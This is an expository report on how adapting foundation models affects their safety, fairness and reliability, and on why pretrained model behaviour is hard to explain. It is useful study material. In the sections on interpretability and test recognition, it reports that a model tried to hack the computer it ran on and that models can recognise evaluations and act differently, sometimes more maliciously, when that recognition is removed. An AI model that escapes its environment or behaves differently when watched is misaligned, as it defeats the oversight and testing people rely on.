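# How adaptation changes the trustworthiness of foundation models, and why the causes are poorly understood

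## Foundation models, adaptation and trustworthiness

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data so that other people can adapt it to many tasks. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chat assistants, and others produce images or video. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, applying it to systems such as GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. They chose the word "foundation" because much depends on such a model even though it is incomplete. They wrote that people should generally adapt a foundation model before using it, and warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the original.

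Adaptation is any step that fits a foundation model to a use, from writing a prompt to retraining the whole network. It usually does what the adapter wants, but it can also change behavior the adapter never checked, such as which requests the model refuses or how it treats different groups of people. *Trustworthy Transfer Learning* (Wu and He, 2025), a survey, divides the subject into two questions: whether knowledge from the original training carries over to the new task, and whether anyone can trust what carries over. Researchers have worked on the first question for decades, but much of the second is still open for foundation models.

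### How a model reaches its users

The developer first collects and filters an enormous quantity of text, images or sound. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict parts of this material, typically the next word or word fragment. Each wrong prediction leads to small corrections to the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but the developer has not yet trained it to behave as an assistant.

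Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Safety training is part of this stage and uses examples and rewards to make the model more likely to refuse requests such as help with a weapon. Finally, the developer builds the model into a system with a chat window, web access and often a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs. A company that downloads only the weights gets the post-trained model without that filter.

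Few organisations could repeat all this, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By contrast, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger one. So most people adapt an existing model instead. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing them. Some models are adapted from models that were themselves adapted, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of the site's downloads to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them. In this report, the starting model is the one an adapter begins with, whether or not it has been safety-trained, and the adapted model is the result.

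### Ways of adapting a model

Suppose a hospital wants a chat model to answer patients' questions. The cheapest way to adapt the model is prompting, in which the hospital writes instructions, perhaps with a few sample answers, and the system places them before each patient's message. The model's weights don't change. They also stay fixed in prompt tuning, where a training procedure searches for a string of numbers to put before the text. As Wu and He note, these learned prompts don't correspond to readable words, so the hospital couldn't check them by reading them.

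Full fine-tuning, at the other extreme, trains all the weights on the hospital's own examples, each a question x with a good answer y. Training gradually raises the probability that the model assigns to each piece of y, given x and the pieces before it. If the starting weights are Φ₀, the result is Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. For GPT-3, this means storing another 350 gigabytes for every task.

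Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 4. The layer then multiplies its input by

W + BA

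instead of W (in practice with a constant scaling factor on BA). B starts at zero, so at the outset the adapted model is identical to the starting model. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, W holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold 98,304 at rank 4. Hu and colleagues applied the method to only some of GPT-3's matrices. They cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, with results about as good as full fine-tuning or better. Hugging Face now hosts hundreds of thousands of these small additions, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026).

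For any question about behaviour, LoRA changes the weights, because the patient is using a model that runs on W + BA, although subtracting BA recovers the original W. A low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move.

Preference training and reinforcement learning also change the weights, either by updating all of them or through a LoRA addition. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model fixed answers to copy, whereas in these methods the model produces several answers and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people or, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, from a program that checks the answers. A hospital could have nurses rate draft replies for clarity. Training would then push the model towards whatever the nurses rewarded, but the drafts they rated might not include any replies to dangerous requests.

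Merging alters the weights by arithmetic alone. Someone takes several models fine-tuned from the same starting weights θ₀, subtracts θ₀ from each to obtain a "task vector" Δθ, and adds the vectors back together:

θ = θ₀ + λ(Δθ₁ + Δθ₂ + …)

The factor λ sets the strength of the additions, and developers choose it by trial on held-out data. The hospital could combine a model for medical questions with one for Spanish this way without access to the data used to train either, but then it could not inspect those data for problems. *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) points out that updates learned separately may interfere with each other once combined. Why merging works as well as it does remains poorly understood, according to *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026).

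### What trustworthiness means, and how to test for it

Researchers have no agreed list of the properties that make a model trustworthy. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability from responsibility. A reliable model does its job accurately and consistently, even in difficult conditions, and a responsible model behaves in line with ethical principles and social values. The paper reviews nine topics under these two headings, from bias to the detection of AI-generated content. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) has a shorter list that includes truthfulness and machine ethics. The seven properties below cover most of what the two lists share, and each comes with a test that the hospital could run on its model.

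| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of questions on the intended task does the model answer correctly? |
| Safety | What share of harmful requests does it answer instead of refusing? |
| Robustness | Does the answer hold when someone adds typing errors, irrelevant details or misleading wording? |
| Fairness | Does the advice stay the same when only the patient's sex or ethnicity changes? |
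| Privacy | Can an outsider extract a real patient's details from the model? |
| Calibration | Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, are about 80% right? |
| Transparency | Can someone who did not build the model find out what an answer rests on? |

Fairness has several definitions, and they can conflict. The table's test is for individual fairness, which means that similar people should get similar results. Demographic parity instead requires a model to give positive results equally often in each group: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A marks the group. If a disease is more common in one group, a perfectly accurate diagnostic model violates this rule. Equalized odds avoids this problem by requiring equal error rates, so that healthy people in both groups have the same chance of a false alarm and sick people have the same chance of a missed diagnosis.

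A standard measure of a model's safety is the attack success rate. Testers give the model a fixed set of harmful requests, score each response 1 if the requester succeeds and 0 if not, and average the scores. A model that answers 12 out of 100 requests has a rate of 12%. Despite the word "attack", the requests can be plain ones that don't try to trick the model.

Papers define a successful attack differently. In *ACTR* (2026), a second language model judges whether the response serves the harmful purpose. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a safety classifier labels each response harmful or not. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the attack success rate as one minus the share of refusals. If fine-tuning damaged a model so badly that it answered every request with gibberish, its attack success rate would be 100% by the refusal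 count but close to zero by the judge's count. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the scoring matches. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect score of 0%, so papers need to report how often the model refuses harmless requests as well.

### The hospital's model before and after

In a typical project, the hospital picks a chat model whose developer has published good safety results, fine-tunes it on past consultations, checks that it still does well on medical exam questions, and puts it on the website. Both tests were sound, but the safety test covered only the starting model. Nobody has measured the safety of the model that patients use, which can matter because fine-tuning can make a model less safe without lowering its exam score. In *SafeTune* (2026), a small Llama model tuned on 8,000 consultations kept almost the same exam score, but the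 share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

Repeating the developer's safety test after fine-tuning would catch a drop like that one. It might still miss problems that patients run into, because patients ask follow-up questions, contradict themselves and leave things out, whereas many safety tests consist of single, clearly worded requests. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scores medical safety over three turns of conversation, and in both of its direct comparisons the medically tuned model did worse than its starting model. Fairness may also change. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) included 40 pairs of test cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. A medically tuned model gave biased judgments in 13 of the pairs, compared with 6 for its starting model. With so few pairs, the gap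 could be partly chance, but an exam score would not reveal such a gap even if it were real.

Medical fine-tuning does not always do harm. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their starting models. One family, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The hospital cannot tell from the subject matter of its data whether fine-tuning will make its model more or less safe, so it has to test the adapted model in conditions close to those on the website.

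### Trustworthy transfer as a research problem

Wu and He formally define trustworthy transfer learning, which aims to improve both the generalization and the trustworthiness of a learning algorithm on a target domain by using latent knowledge from a source domain. In their example, a farmer wants to predict traits of sorghum, such as its nitrogen content, from light reflected by the leaves. Labelled samples are expensive, so the farmer borrows knowledge from another farmer's maize data. The maize farmer wants to know whether the transfer leaks private data, while the sorghum farmer worries that the borrowed knowledge is poisoned or biased.

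Researchers traditionally compare the results of transfer learning with those of learning from the target data alone. For foundation models, the definition needs to use the starting model as the comparison instead, because no hospital would train a chat model only on its own consultations. An adapted model can outperform anything the hospital could have built alone and still be less trustworthy than the model the hospital downloaded.

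Wu and He list six open problems for foundation models. The first is how the results of fine-tuning scale. Researchers have fitted curves that relate performance to the size of the model and of the dataset, but theory does not yet explain how model design and scale bound performance, or how the course of training produces negative transfer, in which the transferred knowledge makes results worse than they would be without it. Choosing a starting model is a related difficulty. A current method predicts how well each candidate will do after fine-tuning, but it must first fine-tune the candidates on small samples, which takes a lot of compute. A hospital with a dozen candidates would want a measure that takes little compute and has some theoretical basis.

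Two more problems concern the data. Model collapse is the gradual degradation of models that learn from the output of earlier models, a growing risk as synthetic text enters both pretraining and fine-tuning. Poisoning is the deliberate planting of bad training data. Experiments suggest that larger models are more susceptible to it during fine-tuning than smaller ones, and there is little theory to explain why. (Wu and He pair poisoning with model stealing, in which an outsider reconstructs parts of a private model by querying it.)

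They also call for risk assessments that the millions of non-experts who now customize models, such as the hospital's web team, can understand and use. None of the six entries is devoted to the loss of refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, even though this is the failure such a team would be least likely to look for.

The remaining problem is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. Wu and He see only fragmented efforts so far. Progress on it would help with several of the other problems. Until researchers know which parts of a network produce its refusals, the hospital cannot tell in advance whether adapting the model to its consultations will disturb them.

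## Why the behaviour of a pretrained model is hard to explain

The hospital's difficulty starts before adaptation, because nobody can fully explain the model it downloads. When Bommasani and colleagues named foundation models in 2021, they wrote that researchers did not clearly know how the models worked, when they would fail or what they could do. They also judged the existing theory of supervised learning inadequate for explaining these models. That theory describes systems trained on examples of the task they will perform, whereas a foundation model is trained to predict text and then used for other tasks.

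Much of this still holds. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, January 2026), a survey of theory about large language models, calls theoretical understanding "disproportionately nascent" and gives two reasons. The models have up to trillions of weights, which makes the course of training extremely hard to analyse mathematically. Large models also show phenomena that small ones lack, such as picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and no single framework covers them all. Theorists therefore can't simply extend conclusions about small models to large ones.

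The "black box" label is partly out of date. Researchers can now trace some individual computations inside commercial models and forecast a model's average prediction error well, but neither ability gives them a general account of how a model will behave.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss. For a text of N tokens (words or word fragments) it is

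L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low loss means good predictions on average, over text like the training text. The formula contains no term for refusals or for unfamiliar inputs. Many different settings of the weights can reach about the same loss, and training returns one of them.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because it has infinitely many solutions and determining x requires more information.

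Underspecification differs from the familiar problem of bad data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped it classify the training images, so retraining it on those images would probably reproduce the fault. When a task is underspecified, the training data don't favour the good clue over the bad one, so two runs of the same training process can produce models with different faults.

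D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs. They changed only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was at best weakly related to accuracy on the pixelated ones, so a developer who kept the copy with the best ordinary score would have learned very little about how it handled pixelated images.

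The same team found the effect in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one pretrained network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random initialisation at that stage. Two of the resulting models had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth type, so a clinic using the fifth type could not have learned of the difference from the standard test.

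*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for language-type models. Yang and Park built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and pretrained small networks on strings of characters giving relations between the cities, such as the distance from one to another, but never their coordinates. They pretrained 278 networks with different seeds, then fine-tuned each on a new task, which was to compute the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The harder test mixed cities from the two regions.

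The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Fifteen runs scored 0.30 or more, and only two of them were among the 27 runs with the lowest loss, about as many as a random draw would give. Accuracy on unmixed questions did not identify the good runs either. The median was 0.89, and networks that failed the mixed test often scored as high on unmixed questions as those that passed.

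Yang and Park trace the difference to representations, the patterns of internal activity that a network forms for each city. When they supplied the true coordinates to a network's internal layers during training, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17, so the improvement depended on the correct geometry. They found no measurement of the pretrained network that reliably identifies the good runs. Their best measurement, taken before any fine-tuning, ranked 7 of the 15 good runs in the top tenth.

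It is less certain how much of this carries over to real language models. Yang and Park also used Pythia, a family of open models with ten public pretraining runs at each of several sizes. They fine-tuned the models from these runs on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds for models with 160 million weights, and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million.

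Other studies of repeated pretraining runs are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained from different seeds disagree about the next token. The disagreement shrinks, grows and then slowly shrinks again during training, but the smaller models never reach the last phase. Scale may therefore remove some of the variation. However, GPT-3 is about 400 times larger than the largest PolyPythias model, and few organisations could afford to pretrain a commercial model dozens of times to measure how much the copies differ.

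### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Even if the loss does not determine a model's behaviour, the training data might explain much of it. But in 2021 Bommasani and colleagues complained that developers selected data on unspecified or unclear principles and disclosed little about it. Most makers of leading commercial models still keep their data private.

Publishing the data would not be enough to make it easy to understand, because there is too much for anyone to read. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports experiments at what it calls academic scale, which used 100 billion tokens per model. That is roughly 75 billion words, which would take a person more than 500 years to read without a break, and commercial developers use far more.

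Without the training data, an outsider often can't tell whether a model worked out a correct answer or recalled it. Gan and colleagues describe how test questions that leak into that data make the two hard to tell apart. Searching for exact copies of a question would not rule out recall, because models can also memorise from many partly overlapping passages.

Even a developer with full access to a model and its training data may not know where to look for the cause of a behaviour. Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. In the Russian case, the sentences repeatedly described the user's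 first language as Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Anthropic had these examples all along, but a customer who saw the same reply would have had no training data to search.

### Average loss and particular abilities

The loss is highly reproducible. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-weight model with different seeds had final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Scores on particular tasks can be much less stable. *Physics of Language Models* compared eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was fairly stable, and so was the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing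 the sensible continuation of a passage.

A large difference in one ability can barely change a model's average loss. Suppose two models differ only on the answers to sums, which make up one token in 10,000, and the first has an average loss of 2.0 on those tokens while the second has 0.2. The second is far better at sums, but its overall loss is only 0.00018 lower, which is less than a fortieth of the standard deviation between repeated runs in the example above.

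Model size also affects downstream performance in a way that pretraining loss does not capture. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger language models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

Forecasting a model's behaviour before it is trained raises further difficulties. Scores vary from one run to the next, even with the same model size and amount of data, which limits how precisely a formula based on those two quantities can predict them. When small models lack an ability, their results also give forecasters no trend to extend to larger models.

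### Tracing a computation inside a model

Most neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. This makes it hard to explain a model by studying each neuron separately. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the neurons' activity as a much larger set of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

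Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable replacement for parts of the model, which has 30 million features and approximately reproduces the original's activity. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph with arrows from each feature to the features it influences, and removed everything that had little effect on the answer.

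One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or first identified the state as Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate others that made the word "Austin" more likely. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this route.

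Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team checked it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. The team then identified the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced.

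Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement reuses the original's attention patterns, which move information between words, without explaining them, and it puts whatever it fails to reproduce into error terms that nobody can interpret. The Dallas graph is good evidence about one answer to one prompt, but it doesn't give a rule for when the model will go through an intermediate step and when a shortcut will decide the answer.

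Newer tools produce output that is easier to read but less precise. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one copy of the model turns a piece of internal activity into a paragraph, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activity accurately, and trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of its variation. The paragraphs contain a substantial number of false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one paragraph named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme are more reliable, as are statements that recur at several points in the text.

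*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic released in July 2026, describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ of the network it computes

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activity at that layer and h_final the activity at the last one, at the same or a later point in the text. The matrix gives the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the end of the computation, over a thousand prompts. Combined with the step that turns final activity into words, it yields a list of words that the model is poised to produce, including ones that never appear in its answer. When a model read code with a bug in it, for example, the list reflected the bug. But the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's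 features lie outside what it can read.

Finding a feature is also easier than predicting what changing it will do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blog overview of the field, describes an example from Anthropic's published assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. Suppressing these features, which may have been labelled correctly, made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had also been contributing to its decisions to hold back.

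Safety audits are also difficult because they have to show that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety, so a developer should be only slightly reassured when it finds no problems.

### When a model recognises a test

Because so much of how models work internally is unexplained, developers rely on testing their behaviour. This works only if a model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use, but a model may detect signs that it is being tested.

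Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response, turned the model's internal activity at each one into a paragraph, and counted the response as showing recognition if any of the 50 paragraphs referred to a test. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's written output never mentioned a test. In real coding sessions the rate was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look like everyday requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The figures are better for comparing tests than as absolute measurements, because in a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the tool detected recognition less often than the model's output stated it openly.

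Recognition matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the Mythos assessment, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, a simpler detector found recognition 8% to 17% of the time. Suppressing it modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Nobody knows how much of the recognition the suppression removed, so the full effect could be larger. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports, more worryingly, that removing signs of recognition sometimes brought out malicious behaviour the model had not otherwise shown.

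All these findings come from Anthropic's research on its own Claude models, so the size of the effect in other models remains unknown. The hospital still has reason to write its safety tests in the style of real patients' messages, because a well-known benchmark may partly measure behaviour specific to benchmarks.

### Whether prediction is understanding enough

Many engineers would reply that none of this amounts to ignorance, because someone who can predict what a model will do under stated conditions understands it in the way that matters. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before thermodynamics explained them, and people improved the engines by measuring their performance.

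The forecasts behind this view are real achievements. Gan and colleagues describe "data mixing laws", which predict the loss on a type of text i from the make-up of the training data:

L_i = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

Here r_j is the share of the training data that comes from source j, such as books or code, and researchers fit c, k and t to the results of small training runs. They can then estimate the loss of a large model on an untried mixture. The consistency of the PolyPythias runs supports the same view. The work on underspecification also supports it in a way, because D'Amour and colleagues recommend more tests of the specific behaviour that an application needs.

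Sceptics add that interpretability has contributed little to the field's successes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives counterexamples. In 2013, for instance, a method for attributing a network's outputs to its inputs helped its inventors find a record-setting image classifier. Such cases suggest that interpretability is useful to engineers, but they don't show that it is necessary. The pace of progress without it suggests that engineers can do without it for many purposes.

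The argument is strongest for a model that stays fixed and works in conditions that testers can sample. A hospital that used a chat model unchanged would learn more from testing it on a thousand realistic patient questions than from the Dallas graph. Even then, testing would miss some failures. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, points out that people can trick a model into giving forbidden answers in a huge number of ways, and can discover each one only by trying it.

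The argument weakens once someone changes the weights. Test results describe the outputs of one set of weights, and fine-tuning produces another. Scaling laws for pretraining predict the loss of the next pretraining run, and similar curves for fine-tuning predict performance on the new task, not how the model's refusals will change. Tests of the starting model would still be informative about the adapted one if two models with the same behaviour responded in the same way to the same fine-tuning.

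Yang and Park tried something close to this in their world of cities. They took networks that had done badly on the mixed questions and trained them to imitate the outputs of one of the best networks. This raised the rate at which their top prediction matched the better network's from 81% to 83% or 84%, but after fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed questions was still only 0.07. In a second version, they trained the same networks to copy the better network's internal activity at one layer, and continued this during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 0.28 in one network and 0.27 in the other. In the smaller Pythia model, copying the activity of a deep layer from a better run raised accuracy on the two-fact questions to 0.40, compared with 0.26 when the model was trained to match its own earlier activity.

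The imitation was imperfect, and the experiment measured skill at geometry, not safety. Still, the networks' outputs became more like those of the better network, while the networks gained none of its ability to learn the new task. A test that compares only outputs could rate two starting models as nearly equivalent even when the same fine-tuning would produce different results in each.

The hospital should test how the adapted model behaves, but it will get the results only after it has chosen a starting model, prepared its data and paid for the training. If the refusals have weakened, the test won't show whether the consultations, the training settings or the starting model caused the change, so the hospital will have to guess which one to change before it tries again.

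## Guarantees and forecasts of performance on a new task

The hospital would like to know how well a model will do its job before paying to train it. Researchers can offer a generalization bound or a forecast. The bound is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, the error on new inputs will with high probability be no larger than a certain number. A forecast has no proof, and people judge it by how accurate past forecasts have been. Theorists were proving bounds for transfer well before anyone spoke of foundation models, but for networks of the size now in use, the bounds are usually too large to help with a decision. Forecasts are more useful, but their accuracy has been uneven.

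### The classical bound

The best-known theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter. A company trains it on mail from its current users (the source domain) and wants to use it for a new user (the target domain), whose mail looks different. Let H be the set of all classifiers that the training method could return. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

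ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The left side, ε_T(h), is the error rate on the new user's mail. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate on the current users' mail, which the company can measure.

The second term measures how much the two kinds of mail differ. Any two classifiers in H can be compared by how often they disagree with each other on source mail and on target mail. Half the divergence, ½d, is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs in H.

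The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. Suppose current users want newsletters but the new user reports them as spam. No single classifier can label newsletters correctly for everyone, so λ is large however similar their mail looks.

Say the filter is wrong on 5% of source mail, half the divergence is 0.30, and the best shared classifier is wrong on 2% of source mail and 3% of target mail. The bound is

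0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.40

So the filter might work perfectly for the new user, or it might get two messages in five wrong, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

½d can be 0.30 even when the domains are not very different. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by mixing unlabelled messages from both domains and training another classifier to tell where each message came from. If that classifier is the best of its kind, ½d equals one minus the sum of its error rates on the two domains. A classifier that is right 65% of the time on each domain therefore gives 1 − (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.30. A classifier could tell a hospital's consultations from ordinary web text almost every time, which would push ½d close to 1 and make the bound uninformative.

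The proof shows why the bound can be loose. Let h* be the best shared classifier. On target mail, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on target mail exceeds their disagreement on source mail by at most ½d. On source mail they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the theorem. The looseness comes from the ½d term, which depends on the pair of classifiers in H whose rate of disagreement changes most between source and target mail, even if the rate for h and h* barely changes. A large neural network can represent so many classifiers that the rate for some pair will nearly always change a great deal.

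Labelled examples from the target help. If the company trains on a mixture, giving weight α to target error and 1 − α to source error, the allowance for the difference between domains shrinks to (1 − α)(½d + λ). With α at one half, the 0.35 in the example becomes 0.175. But training then depends more on a small target sample, so chance has a larger effect. The best α depends on how much data there is of each kind.

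Many later theorems have the same form, which Wu and He write as target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + remainder. The theorems differ mainly in their measure of discrepancy, and some of the newer measures are easier to compute or allow more than two classes. The remainder usually still contains a term like λ, which nobody can estimate without labels from the target.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, checked whether such bounds produce usable numbers. They reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. Many of the bounds involve a maximum over every classifier in H, which nobody can calculate for a neural network. An approximate search can underestimate that maximum, and the result is then no longer a guarantee.

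They then computed four bounds, two of which they had adapted themselves, on images of digits and on chest X-rays. In the X-ray task, the source data were one large collection and 20% of another, the target data were the remaining 80%, and the network had to recognise images with no abnormal finding. They made the conditions easy by ensuring that every kind of target image also occurred in the source and by assuming perfect knowledge of how much more common each image was in the target. All four bounds were still above 1, which made them uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

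The bounds were high partly because they grow with the distance training moves the weights, and training from scratch moves them a long way. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore trained the network briefly on part of the data and measured the distance from there. Some of the bounds then dropped below 1. The tightest needed target labels, but a close second did not need them because it counted source images more heavily when they resembled the target. Even this bound limits only the average error of networks drawn at random from around the trained network, and does not guarantee the performance of the trained network itself.

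### Bounds for fine-tuned models

The hospital's position is different from the spam filter company's. It has target examples with good answers from its own past consultations, but it has only the trained chat model, not the data used to train it. Theorists call this hypothesis transfer because only the trained model, which they call a hypothesis, carries over to the new task. The quantity to bound is now the generalization gap, the difference between the adapted model's error on the examples used to adapt it and its error on fresh examples of the same kind.

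One approach ties the gap to how far fine-tuning moves the weights. If the weights can move only a little, the model has little capacity to memorise chance patterns in the training data. The bound in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) depends mainly on the size of the weights in each layer, which comes mostly from pretraining, and the distance the weights move, which the person fine-tuning can limit. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tradeoff in which a larger permitted distance lets the network fit more but makes the bound worse. Penalising distance also keeps fine-tuning close to a linear model that is easier to analyse, according to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), though too strong a penalty can hurt results on the task.

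Distance alone treats all directions as equally risky. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, take the shape of the loss into account. Leaving out constants and small terms, their bound on the gap for a network with L layers and n training examples is

Σᵢ √( max vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ / n ), summed over layers i = 1 to L

Here vᵢ lists the changes to the weights in layer i, and Hᵢ⁺ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. A short move along a sharply curved direction can add much more than a long move along a nearly flat one.

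Across seven ways of fine-tuning, this measure rose and fell with the real gap and was on a similar scale, unlike earlier bounds. It is less useful for forecasting, because the changes vᵢ exist only after training. The maximum also runs over all possible examples, including unseen ones. Ju and colleagues suggest taking it over the training, validation and test sets together, but anyone who has a test set can measure the error directly.

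### Counting what LoRA trains

PAC-Bayes theory is the other main approach, and it underlies most attempts at bounds for language models. Before looking at the data, the analyst fixes a "prior" P, a spread of possible weights, for instance a cloud around the starting model. After training, a second cloud Q surrounds the adapted weights. For a loss between 0 and 1 and N independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

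average true loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has departed from P, and a larger value weakens the guarantee. The value is small when the analyst could nearly have guessed the result beforehand, and large when the result depends heavily on the particular training examples.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, applies this to LoRA. For m adapted matrices, each with d rows and k columns, at rank r, the penalty grows like

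√( m·r(d + k) / N )

apart from constants and logarithms. The product m·r(d + k) is the number of weights that LoRA trains, so the formula compares trained weights with training examples.

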